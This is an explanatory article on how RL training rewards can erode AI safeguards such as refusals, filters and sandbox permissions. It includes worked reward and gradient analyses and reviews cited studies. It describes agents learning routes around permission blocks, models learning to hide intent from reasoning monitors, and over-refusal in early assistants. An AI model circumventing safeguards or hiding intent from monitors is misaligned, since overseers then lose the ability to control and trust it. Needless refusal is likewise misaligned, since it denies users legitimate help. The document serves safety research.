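# When training optimization acts as an adversary to a safeguard

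## What does it mean for training to work against a safeguard?

A large language model goes through several rounds of training before release, and a later round can weaken what an earlier one taught. This matters most for safeguards, meaning anything that should stop a model from doing harm, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests, a filter on the model's output or a sealed test environment. Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. If getting past a safeguard scores better than respecting it, training pushes against the safeguard, whether or not the developer intends it.

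Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help making a poison. The model's ordinary answers are curt, so the developer trains it further on a score for helpfulness. The score comes from people's judgements of answers about recipes, spreadsheets and travel plans, where people nearly always rate a full answer above a refusal. The training prompts also include a few dangerous requests. The model refuses most of them, the refusals score low, and each update makes refusals a little rarer, even though the developer only wanted to improve the ordinary answers.

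The example is invented, but the low score is realistic. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained scoring models on the helpfulness part of a public set of human preferences, the harmlessness part, or both. They gave each model pairs of responses to dangerous requests, one a refusal and the other an answer. The helpfulness-only models scored the refusal higher in 0.22% of cases and the harmlessness-only models in 95.78%. Even the models trained on both parts scored it higher less than half the time (41.56%). These results show that a naive helpfulness score favors answering dangerous requests. Tanwar and Atanasova did not train a chat model on these scores, so how many refusals it would lose is unknown from their work. The scoring models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

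### How a score changes a model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes the loop that does the work. The model in training is the policy, which means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses: given the poison request, it might refuse 95 times in 100 and answer 5 times. The policy writes responses, something scores each of them, and the score is the reward, the number that the developer has set training to raise. A gradient update then changes the model's weights slightly. In simplified form:

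change in weights ∝ (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes this response more likely)

The baseline is often the average reward in the batch. Training makes responses that score above it more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose the model responds to the poison request 100 times, with 95 refusals that score 0.2 each and 5 answers that score 0.8 each. The average score is 0.23. Each answer scores 0.57 above the average, so the update strongly raises its probability, while each refusal scores only 0.03 below and has its probability lowered slightly. The next batch will probably contain a few more answers, which the next update will reinforce in turn. If the model had refused all 100 times with the same score, every score would have equalled the average and the update would have changed nothing, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already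 does occasionally.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies finished examples, and each update makes the next word of the example more likely, so the model learns to imitate it. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also gives negative feedback about responses to avoid. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a harmful answer directly only if someone has put one among the examples, but reinforcement learning can strengthen one that the model produces itself, even though nobody looked for it.

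Rewards come from two main sources. One is a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score responses. People choose the better of two responses, and the model learns to give that one the higher score. The scoring models of Tanwar and Atanasova were reward models. The other source is an objective check, which gives a verifiable reward. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines this reward as a function that returns 1 when the answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, with mathematics and working code as the usual cases. The check doesn't measure danger, so a model that declines a coding task because the task looks risky gets 0, the same reward it would get for broken code.

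Many training runs also include a brake. The KL penalty is a charge for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy of the model as it stood before the run. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where β sets the weight of the charge, and a smaller β allows more change. The effect of β is easy to underrate. At the optimum of this formula, the odds of answering rather than refusing equal the old odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two responses. In the poison example the gap is 0.6. With β at 1, the share of answers rises from 5% to about 9%. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 95%.

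Cho and colleagues used values of 0.001 and below for their own models, but they also stopped training early, and a run that stops early may end far from the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent runs omit the penalty entirely. The penalty also gives safeguards no special protection, since it applies to a change in how the model talks about spreadsheets on the same terms as a change in what it refuses.

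### Safeguards inside and outside the model

The refusals in the example are a learned safeguard. They exist only as a tendency in the model's weights, which change with each update. Training can therefore wear a learned safeguard away, or narrow it until it covers only the crudest requests.

External safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, a permission the model lacks, or a test environment with no internet access, are outside the model, so gradient updates don't change them. But updates can teach the model to get past them. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, is being trained to repair a program, and a permission blocks the quickest repair. Attempts that end at the block score 0. In one attempt in a thousand, the agent happens to find a way around the block, finishes the repair and scores 1. The update makes every step of that attempt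 more likely, including the way around the block, so the permission system stops the agent less often even though the system itself hasn't changed.

Something close to this has happened with monitors that look for cheating in coding tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. But once training optimized against the monitor, models learned to hide their intent.

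In practice, the two kinds of safeguard depend on each other. A sealed environment may have gone unbreached for months mainly because the model never tried to get out, and the habit of not trying is a learned safeguard, which training can erode. For both kinds, circumvention means that the harm the safeguard should have stopped happens anyway, whether by accident or through something that looks deliberate.

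### Opposing, indifferent and supporting rewards

Whether training works against a safeguard depends on how outcomes in which the safeguard held compare with outcomes in which it was circumvented.

A reward is opposing if it is higher on average when circumvention occurs. The helpfulness score in the poison example is an opposing reward with respect to refusals. Khursheed and colleagues use "opposing RL" in much the same sense, for reinforcement learning that works against the rules a model has learned. They apply it both to a malicious grader and to a coding environment that accidentally rewards cheating. The definition ignores motive, which seems right, since the update is calculated the same way whether or not the opposition is intended. Motive does affect how often such rewards occur. In one of their experiments, Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded harmful answers, a set-up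 they call "very contrived". Opposing rewards that arise by mistake, as in the spreadsheet example, don't require a contrived set-up.

A reward is indifferent if its average is the same whether or not circumvention occurs. A check on answers to school mathematics is a likely example, because neither a right answer nor a wrong one harms anybody. Cho and colleagues prove that if success at the task and safety are statistically independent in the reference model, the optimum of the formula with the KL penalty has exactly the same rate of safe responses as that model (in the general case, the change depends on a covariance between the two). This result describes an ideal endpoint and depends heavily on the independence assumption. Training on an indifferent reward can still damage a safeguard, because the same weights serve many behaviours. Practice at mathematics may shift how the model responds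 to a request for poison. Such a change, on prompts that were not part of the training, is called spillover. The damage can be severe, but the reward does not rise as refusals fall, so there is no direct pressure for the damage to continue.

A reward is supporting if it is lower on average when the safeguard is circumvented. Developers build such rewards on purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes one that scores each response to a safety-related prompt separately for safety and helpfulness, and gives truly unsafe content zero however helpful it is. The model can still score well on a dangerous request by explaining its refusal or offering a safe alternative.

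Supporting rewards can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an early case, in which training had pushed models too far towards harmlessness and not far enough towards helpfulness. It suggests that plain refusal is probably very easy to learn. The developers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which moved the mix back towards the score in the poison example.

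Developers have recently used a single reward to discourage both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, but the trade-off persists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on a mix of harmless, borderline and harmful prompts, with a judge scoring all the responses. During reinforcement learning, the developer measured an 8.3% relative rise in refusals of harmful requests and a 10.5% fall in compliance with harmless ones. A later stage, in which one final model learns from several specialised ones, reduced refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

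These labels apply to a reward and a safeguard on a particular set of prompts, not to a whole training run. The helpfulness score opposes refusals on the poison request but has no bearing on them when the prompt is about spreadsheets. A modern run also mixes many rewards. For Beam, safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the data mixture during the safety-specialised model's reinforcement learning, so we can infer little from a supporting reward on those tasks about which way the other 95% pushed.

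### From jailbreakers to training

People who write inputs meant to make a model break its safety training are known as jailbreakers, and their successes are the usual reason for thinking that training would defeat safeguards too. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. People keep finding ways past the safeguards on language models.
2. Training is also a search, for whatever scores well.
3. Training searches for the same thing as those people do.
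4. So the record of human attacks indicates what training would find.

Most informal versions of the argument go straight from the claim that training is a search to the conclusion that it acts as an adversary to the safeguard. They leave out the premise that needs support, which is that training searches for the same thing an adversary would.

The LessWrong post *Where does adversarial pressure come from* shows how the gap arises through an exchange between a pessimist and a sceptic. The pessimist holds that a superintelligent system would put every safety measure under enormous optimization pressure. The sceptic agrees that a misaligned system would game its rules, but asks why anyone would have a misaligned system in the first place. The post's answer is that every safety measure rests on assumptions, for example that the training data contains only good examples or that testing would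 catch a bad habit. A learning system is built to find out what is true, so if one of these assumptions is false, a better learner is more dangerous, and the developer ends up wishing for a weaker one. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, also on LessWrong, makes the related claim that the systems that call for a security mindset all involve learning, whether or not they work against anyone.

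This is a fair case for treating training as a search that may find holes in a safeguard, but it does not show that training will teach the model to exploit them. A model can learn that a filter misses requests in a certain style without becoming more likely to write in that style. Training makes the style more likely only if using it earns a higher reward.

A jailbreaker searches for a prompt that gets a harmful answer from fixed weights, whereas reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise the reward on prompts the developer chooses. When the reward opposes the safeguard, both searches favour breaking it. Training can alter a refusal directly, without a clever prompt, so the record of human jailbreaks may understate the danger to learned safeguards. The record may also overstate it, because training reinforces only what the model sometimes does on its own, while a determined person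 can spend weeks on an input that no training set contains. When the reward is indifferent to the safeguard, circumventing it scores no better on average than anything else, so a long list of successful jailbreaks is weak evidence that training would move towards circumvention. When the reward supports the safeguard, training favours responses in which it holds. The premise depends on which kind of reward is in use, not on the word "adversary", which some people would reserve for an opponent with intentions. A developer cannot tell whether the reward opposes the safeguard from the purpose of the training, which in the poison example was to give better help with spreadsheets.

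## How can one tell which way a reward pushes?

A developer can find out which way a reward pushes by collecting many responses to the same dangerous request, marking the ones in which the safeguard held, and checking whether those responses score higher or lower than the others. The developer can also use the same data to estimate how far training would move the model.

### From a gap in reward to a change in refusals

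In a run with a KL penalty, the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty is, for any one prompt,

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's responses. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Cho and colleagues prove the formula by showing that any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from this one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions, so no other policy does as well.

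Call exp(reward/β) the boost of a response. To find the new share of safe responses, add up the new probabilities of all the responses in which the safeguard held. Let "safe" be 1 for those responses and 0 for the rest, and take every average over the reference model's responses. Then

new safe share = average of (safe × boost) ÷ average boost

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of "safe" is the old safe share, so subtracting it from both sides gives

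new safe share − old safe share = Cov(safe, boost) ÷ average boost

The average boost is always positive, so the safe share falls if the covariance is negative, rises if it is positive and does not change if it is zero.

Cho and colleagues state this result as an upper bound: the size of the change is at most the size of the covariance divided by the average boost. The last line of their proof is the stronger result, the equation above, and dropping its sign gives the bound. The difference matters in practice because the bound would still hold if the real change were much smaller, or zero, and because the sign is what a developer wants to know.

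Suppose the reference model refuses a class of harmful requests 90% of the time and answers the other 10%, and β is 0.5. Give refusals a reward of 0. (Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to every reward multiplies every boost by the same factor, which cancels.) If an answer earns 1, its boost is exp(2), or about 7.39, against 1 for a refusal. The average boost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.64, and the new share of refusals is 0.9 ÷ 1.64, or about 55%. The other two cases work the same way:

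| Reward for answering, minus reward for refusing | Average boost | Cov(safe, boost) | Refusals at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (opposing) | 1.64 | −0.575 | about 55% |
| 0 (indifferent) | 1.00 | 0 | 90% |
| −1 (supporting) | 0.91 | +0.078 | about 98.5% |

The opposing reward lowers the refusal rate by 35 percentage points and the supporting one raises it by only 8.5, although both change the odds of refusal by the same factor of 7.39. When a model already refuses most harmful requests, its refusal rate can fall much further than it can rise.

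Cho and colleagues also prove a looser bound for cases where safety and reward are related. It is the square root of the chi-squared divergence (another measure of how far a distribution has moved) between the new policy and the old one. For the opposing reward in the table, the bound is 1.17, which rules nothing out because no share can change by more than 1.

### When equal averages mislead

The labels "opposing", "indifferent" and "supporting" are based on average rewards, but the equation uses the boost, which can give a different result. Suppose every refusal scores 0.5, while half of the harmful answers score 0 and the other half score 1. The averages are equal, so the reward is labelled "indifferent". But exp(reward/β) grows faster as the reward rises, so the answers that score 1 gain more than the answers that score 0 lose. Refusals therefore fall from 90% to about 85% with β at 0.5,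 and to about 11% with β at 0.1.

The reason is that training shifts the harmful answers towards the ones that score well, which score higher than a refusal. The scatter in scores has to come from differences between the responses, because noise in the grading averages out. This is why Cho and colleagues assume that safety and success are statistically independent, a stronger condition than equal averages. They suggest that a well-designed verifiable reward can meet this condition by giving no reward outside its own task. A reward that gives the same score to every response to a dangerous request meets the condition on that request, since all the boosts are equal.

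A small β also makes tiny gaps matter. At 0.001, the largest β that Cho and colleagues used, a gap of 0.001 multiplies the odds of answering by 2.7, which lowers a 90% refusal rate to about 77% at the optimum. A panel of human raters could not reliably measure a gap that small.

Pooling scores across different kinds of prompts can also mislead. Suppose a batch contains 90 spreadsheet requests, each with a safe response that scores 0.9, and 10 requests for a poison, with nine refusals that score 0.2 and one answer that scores 0.8. On the poison requests, answering scores 0.6 higher than refusing, so the reward pushes against the safeguard. Over the whole batch, however, safe responses average 0.84 and the unsafe one scores 0.80, which makes the reward seem to support the safeguard. The highest-scoring response depends on the prompt, so the comparison has to be between responses to the same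 prompt, or at least to prompts of the same kind.

Some models refuse so consistently that a developer would wait a long time for an unsafe response to score. The developer can instead score ready-made pairs like those Tanwar and Atanasova used. This shows whether an answer would be rewarded, but not how often the model would produce it, and a ready-made answer may score differently from the model's own.

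### The push at each update

If a run stops well before the optimum, it is more useful to know how the policy changes from one update to the next.

Imagine a policy with only two outcomes, circumvention with probability p and no circumvention with probability 1 − p, and a single adjustable number z that sets p through the usual softmax rule, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Let the gap be the average reward with circumvention minus the average reward without it. If z rises slightly, p rises by p(1 − p) times as much, so the average reward rises by p(1 − p) × gap for each unit of z. The natural policy gradient is a version of reinforcement learning that divides this slope by a measure of how sensitive the policy is to z, which here is also p(1 − p). What remains is a step in z equal to the learning rate times the gap. Converting this back to a change in p gives

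change in p ≈ learning rate × p(1 − p) × gap

The product p(1 − p) × gap equals the covariance between circumvention and reward under the current policy. So the test for a single update is the same as the test for the optimum, except that it uses the plain reward instead of the boost and the current model instead of the reference model.

The equation also links early stopping to the KL penalty. After t updates, the odds of circumvention have grown by a factor of exp(learning rate × gap × t). The KL optimum gives the same factor when β equals 1/(learning rate × t). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gap of 1, twenty updates without any penalty reduce refusals from 90% to about 55%, just as β = 0.5 did above. Stopping early therefore limits the growth in circumvention even without a penalty, and it may be the limit that matters when β is very small.

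The factor p(1 − p) is largest when circumvention happens half the time and shrinks towards zero as it becomes rare. Under the natural policy gradient, with the same learning rate and gap, a circumvention that starts at one in a thousand reaches one in two after about 70 updates. One that starts at one in a million takes only about twice as long, 140 updates. The ordinary policy gradient, which skips the division, is much slower. It changes p in proportion to p²(1 − p)², so the climb from one in a thousand takes about 10,000 updates. Practical training methods rescale gradients differently, so these figures are not forecasts.

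Both figures also assume that the developer knows the averages exactly, but a real run estimates them from samples. If the run samples 100,000 responses, a circumvention with a probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, training can't reinforce it, however large the reward would have been. Similarly, even a large penalty for escaping from a test environment has no effect if the model never escapes during training.

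### The price of keeping the safeguard

A developer can also require a minimum level of safety and let training find the best reward within that limit. The standard method adds a term to the objective:

average reward − β × KL + λ × (safe share − required share)

λ is a Lagrange multiplier that acts as a bonus for every safe response. Training adjusts it until the policy just meets the requirement. At the solution, λ measures how much of the objective the developer gives up for each extra unit of safety required. If the policy would meet the requirement without the bonus, the constraint doesn't bind and λ is zero.

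In the example with the opposing reward, answering earns 1 more than refusing. To keep refusals at 90%, the bonus has to cancel that gap, so the multiplier λ is 1, and requiring one more percentage point of refusals would lower the reward by about 0.01. To get 98.5%, λ has to be 2. If the developer requires only 50%, λ is zero because training leaves refusals at 55% even without a bonus, so one can't tell from λ that the reward still opposes the safeguard just as strongly.

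A developer could also see a positive λ and wrongly conclude that the reward pushes against refusals. If the reward is indifferent and the developer requires 95% refusals, λ is about 0.37 because the KL penalty discourages moving the model beyond its original 90%. So the multiplier measures the pressure from the reward only if the requirement equals the reference model's own safe share. In the two-outcome example, λ then equals the reward gap when the reward is opposing and zero when it is indifferent or supporting.

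In practice, the training software raises λ when the measured share of safe responses is too low and lowers it, though never below zero, when the share is high enough. A developer can watch λ during the run, so it is an easy gauge to use. But its size depends on the scale of the reward, so values from runs with different reward scales can't be compared directly. It also depends on the classifier that decides which responses count as safe. If the classifier misses a kind of circumvention, λ doesn't account for it.

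The multiplier λ depends on more than the reward and the safeguard. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured a related quantity in the opposite situation, where safety training damages general ability. They divided the points lost on tests of knowledge and reasoning by the points gained on tests of safety. When they trained all the attention heads (small units that move information between words) of a Llama model, the average safety score rose from 67.2 to 90.6 and the average ability score fell from 66.1 to 36.8, a ratio of about 1.25. When they trained only a quarter of the heads, chosen in advance as unlikely to cause conflict, the model became about as safe and the ratio was only 0.19. The training data were the same, so the ratio depended heavily on which weights training could change. Their ratio is an average over a whole run, whereas λ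 measures the trade-off for the last unit, but a multiplier from a real model must also depend on which weights training can change.

### Gradients that point against each other

All of these measures need someone to score and label responses. Researchers have also looked for conflict directly in the weights. Training lowers a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest, so each training step goes the opposite way. Researchers can compute one gradient for the task and another for safety, typically using examples of harmful requests paired with refusals for the safety gradient. They then take the cosine of the angle between the two, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the cosine is negative, a small step that improves the task makes the model less safe. If it is zero, such a step has almost no effect on safety.

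*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this cosine for supervised fine-tuning on data with different shares of harmful examples. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three quarters and −0.16 when all of the data were harmful. This steady fall suggests that the cosine tracks opposition. Since even entirely harmful data gave only −0.16, a reading of −0.05 from another dataset would not be negligible.

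Other results from Yi and colleagues show that a cosine near zero guarantees little about a model's safety. After ordinary fine-tuning on data with 5% harmful examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 34.9% of harmful test prompts. They don't report a cosine for that share, but if it falls linearly between their first two readings, it would be almost exactly zero at 5%. The damage could be large despite a near-zero cosine because the cosine ignores the length of the gradients and the number of steps, or because it averages over a dataset in which a few examples cause most of the damage.

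Measurements on harmless data differ. Yi and colleagues interpret their cosine of 0.02 as showing no conflict. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the cosine at each step while fine-tuning a Llama model on mathematics and code. It was mostly negative for both, though it fluctuated around zero and was positive for some batches. These findings may be compatible, because Yi and colleagues used a smaller model and sentiment classification as their default task, and a cosine that keeps changing sign could easily average out near zero.

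Averaging can also hide conflict between parts of a model. Cai and colleagues computed a separate cosine for each attention head and sorted the heads into four equal groups. Their published scores are rescaled. Converted back to cosines, the group averages for the Llama model are about −0.26, −0.04, 0.10 and 0.34. The four average 0.03, close to the value that Yi and colleagues interpreted as harmony, yet a quarter of the heads show a clear conflict. When Cai and colleagues also accounted for how much the model's performance depended on each head, they found few high-conflict heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. They looked only at the query projections, one of several sets of weights in each head, so the pattern may differ in the other weights.

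Zhang and colleagues suggest why conflict in a small part of the model might go unnoticed. In Llama, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the squared size of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. A task gradient that spreads over many directions can therefore have a small overall cosine with the safety gradient while still pushing hard along the few directions where the safety gradient is concentrated.

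Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the task gradient that lay along the main safety directions whenever the two gradients conflicted. Ordinary fine-tuning on code raised the Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 28.5%. With the conflicting part removed, the model complied with none in their test, and its coding score was almost the same (98.0% against 98.3%). This is better evidence than the cosines alone because it links the conflict to the damage. But the resulting model was safer than the original, so the method may have done more than prevent harm. They left the task gradient unchanged whenever it agreed with safety, so steps that improved safety could have accumulated.

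#### Why a cosine near zero is hard to read

Large models have billions of weights, and in a space with that many dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in a billion dimensions is typically about 0.00003. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that cosines over all the weights are therefore near zero, and they found values of about 0.006 even for statistically significant relations.

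It would be fairer to compare a cosine of 0.006 with the cosines between the safety gradient and the gradients of several tasks known not to affect refusals. The value is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1 but about two hundred times the typical value for random directions, and neither comparison is quite right. Gradients are concentrated in a few directions, so the gradients of two unrelated tasks may well have a larger cosine than two random directions.

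Bach and colleagues tried to improve the measure by using only the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most within a given component. In one component of a Qwen model's last layer, this raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119 for examples with the largest gradients, and from 0.027 to 0.104 for examples with moderate ones. In the middle layers, they found no relation between the size of an example's gradient and its direction. In Llama, the relation was weaker and appeared in a different component.

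Bach and colleagues compared task gradients with the direction from the aligned model back to its pretrained version, not with a safety gradient, so their numbers aren't directly comparable to those of Yi and colleagues. Their interpretation of the sign also conflicts with their formulas. The formulas define the task gradient as the gradient of a loss, and training steps go against that gradient, so a positive cosine should mean a step away from the pretrained model. Bach and colleagues interpret it as a step towards that model. This conflict needs to be resolved before anyone relies on the test, because the sign is its main output.

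Even a score with the correct sign can predict the size of the damage poorly. Cai and colleagues tested how well their gradient score predicted the ability lost per point of safety gained. Across the four groups of heads, the correlation was 0.96 for Llama, 0.77 for Mistral and 0.62 for Qwen. On a single test of general knowledge, it fell to −0.13 for Llama. In Qwen, the group that lost the most ability per point of safety had an average cosine slightly above zero. Four groups per model are very few for a correlation, but these failures are enough to rule out using the cosine as a measure of lost ability. When the score also included how much the model relied on each head, the correlations were between 0.73 and 1.00.

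### Prompts and changes that the test misses

The covariance test covers only the prompts in the training set, so it misses spillover to other prompts. Its derivation assumes that training can adjust the responses to one prompt without affecting the responses to any other. No answer to a mathematics prompt circumvents a safeguard against poisons, so the equation predicts that training on mathematics won't change refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on a set of mathematics problems, and after five passes it complied with 7.6% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. They used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. In Cho and colleagues' runs with a verifiable reward, harmful answers stayed about as common as before. But both methods update weights that are shared across prompts, so the gap in the derivation remains under either one.

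Gradient cosines can detect some of this spillover because they compare a step on one set of prompts with its effect on another. For the same reason, a negative cosine doesn't show that a reward is opposing. In the mathematics runs, nothing rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. A developer who finds a negative cosine knows that the training may damage refusals, but still has to compare rewards on dangerous requests to find out whether the training also rewards that damage.

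The covariance can also change during the run. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks by permitted means, while circumventing a permission would succeed 90% of the time. The gap in success rates is 0.7, and the reward pushes strongly against the safeguard. If the agent's skill improves until permitted methods succeed 85% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.05. If the agent had instead started with easy tasks and moved on to harder ones, the gap would have grown, and a measurement from the first day would have missed most of the pressure. Spillover can have a similar effect, because practice on other tasks may make a circumvention likely enough to appear for the first time, and its reward affects training only once it appears.

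Measurements in the weights also go out of date. Cai and colleagues list "conflict drift" among their method's limitations because they map the conflict only once, before training, and the high-conflict heads may shift afterwards. The cosines that Zhang and colleagues tracked changed sign repeatedly within a single run. A developer therefore has to repeat the comparison during training, using fresh responses from the current model and any new circumventions found since the last check.

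## What happens to refusals when helpfulness is rewarded?

The helpfulness score in the poison example is the clearest case of a reward that opposes a safeguard. Researchers have studied the conflict between helpfulness and refusals for years because developers want chat models to be both helpful and harmless.

### One scorer for two aims

Anthropic measured the conflict early, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful response. Others red-teamed the models, trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and chose the more harmful response.

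The researchers then trained reward models, which they call preference models, on 42,000 of these comparisons, varying the share of red-teaming data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other kind. Scores unrelated to harm would favor the less harmful response about half the time, so a result far below half means that the models trained only on helpfulness usually scored the more harmful response higher. On these prompts, a pure helpfulness score therefore works against the safeguard.

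Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data eased the conflict between the two, especially in large models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). They suggest that a scorer trained on both may first identify the type of request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do this better. If so, the same scorer can rate a refusal higher when a user asks for a poison recipe and a full answer higher when a user asks about spreadsheets.

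Crowdworkers judged the policies trained on mixed scores to be very helpful and much less harmful than policies trained for helpfulness alone. The KL penalty explains little of this result. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually came to less than 0.1. A reward gap of 0.4 means that people would prefer one response about 60% of the time, so even a mild preference for answering a dangerous request would have raised the reward by about four times the penalty.

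Training made some early policies so cautious that they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to their own instructions, which had red-teaming workers always choose the worse response. The resulting data showed what a model should avoid but hardly ever what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They planned to collect new data in which workers chose the best response.

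### Harm as a constraint

With a single mixed score, the exchange rate between help and harm depends on whatever data went into it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, made the exchange rate explicit. Their annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and treated the two questions independently. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm data, with a cost of zero marking the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training then had to solve

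maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The weight on cost is the multiplier λ of the previous section.

Dai and colleagues first stated a stronger requirement, that no response to any prompt should have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead. For example, ninety responses with a cost of −1 and ten harmful ones with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which meets the limit when d is zero even though one response in ten is harmful. The training prompts also included some unrelated to safety, and safe answers to those may have lowered the average further.

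Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new training prompts. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original. Dai and colleagues also report a better balance than they got from a fixed weighting of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. They chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts, which left plenty of room to improve on both measures. A model that already refuses nearly every dangerous request would be a harder test, because rewarding helpfulness could undo many more refusals.

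In related work on the same starting model, *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the label "safe", which seems to contradict the idea that helpfulness and safety conflict. But that comparison pools responses to many different prompts, which can hide a preference for compliance on the dangerous ones, as the batch of spreadsheet and poison requests showed. The result may also be partly genuine, because a safe response can be useful. If the safe responses in a dataset are more than bare refusals, a helpfulness scorer will mark them down less.

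Later methods mostly keep the constraint and change how training enforces it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies its limit, and adds a statistical test that the model must pass with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO, which turns the problem into supervised learning. Its own method freezes the model's weights and applies the trade-off while the model writes. Because the weights don't change, training can't remove the model's refusals, but a high enough helpfulness score could still outweigh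 the cost.

### What a mixed scorer keeps

In 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova used Anthropic's data to examine the mixed scorer itself. They trained 54 reward models, one for each combination of three training sets, six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and three random seeds. The table gives the reward models' average accuracy on five safety tests. The right response is a refusal in every row except the last. XSTest contains harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar.

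| Test | Helpfulness only | Both | Harmlessness only | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 0.2% | 41.6% | 95.8% | 0.43 |
| Questions that a model should not answer | 11.2% | 31.2% | 88.7% | 0.33 |
| Offensive requests | 18.7% | 87.0% | 99.0% | 0.87 |
| XSTest, harmful | 11.5% | 86.1% | 98.7% | 0.86 |
| XSTest, harmless | 91.4% | 63.9% | 5.8% | 0.68 |

Retention is the share of items the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one of the single-aim models got right. Across all the tests, it averaged about 57% for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that coarse habits such as simple refusal survive joint training while subtler skills suffer. The table only partly supports this conclusion, because refusal of offensive requests survived but refusal of dangerous requests, which is no subtler, mostly did not.

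The retention figures also make the loss look bigger than it was, because they compare the mixed model with two specialists combined. On the harmlessness tests, one specialist usually prefers the refusal and the other the answer, so at least one of them is right on more than 90% of the items on average. Retention on those tests (62%) therefore adds little to the mixed model's own accuracy (61%). On the helpfulness tests, the two specialists together got a smaller share of items right, but the mixed model still had to retain items that only the harmlessness-only model had got right.

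On the 17 helpfulness tests, the helpfulness-only models averaged about 51% and the mixed models about 50%. On the five tests where the right response is clearly a refusal (the four in the table and one more), the harmlessness-only models averaged 96% and the mixed models 66%. Adding helpfulness data therefore reduced refusals far more than adding harmlessness data reduced helpfulness. This may be partly because Anthropic had collected more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness ones.

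On some helpfulness tests, the harmlessness-only models scored much higher than the helpfulness-only models, with 74% against 23% in one of them. These tests pair a correct answer with one that looks helpful but is wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova see this result as a sign of robustness. It could equally be a lucky bias, since a model that gives eager answers low scores will do well wherever the eager answer is the wrong one.

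They also identified the neurons, or individual units, in the models that were most active on each kind of data. About half were common to both aims, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, whereas switching off the neurons tied to only one aim lowered it by 1.2 points at most. In the single-aim models, switching off the important neurons often improved accuracy on the opposite aim. But nearly all of those changes moved accuracy towards chance, which would also happen if the scorer had become noisier.

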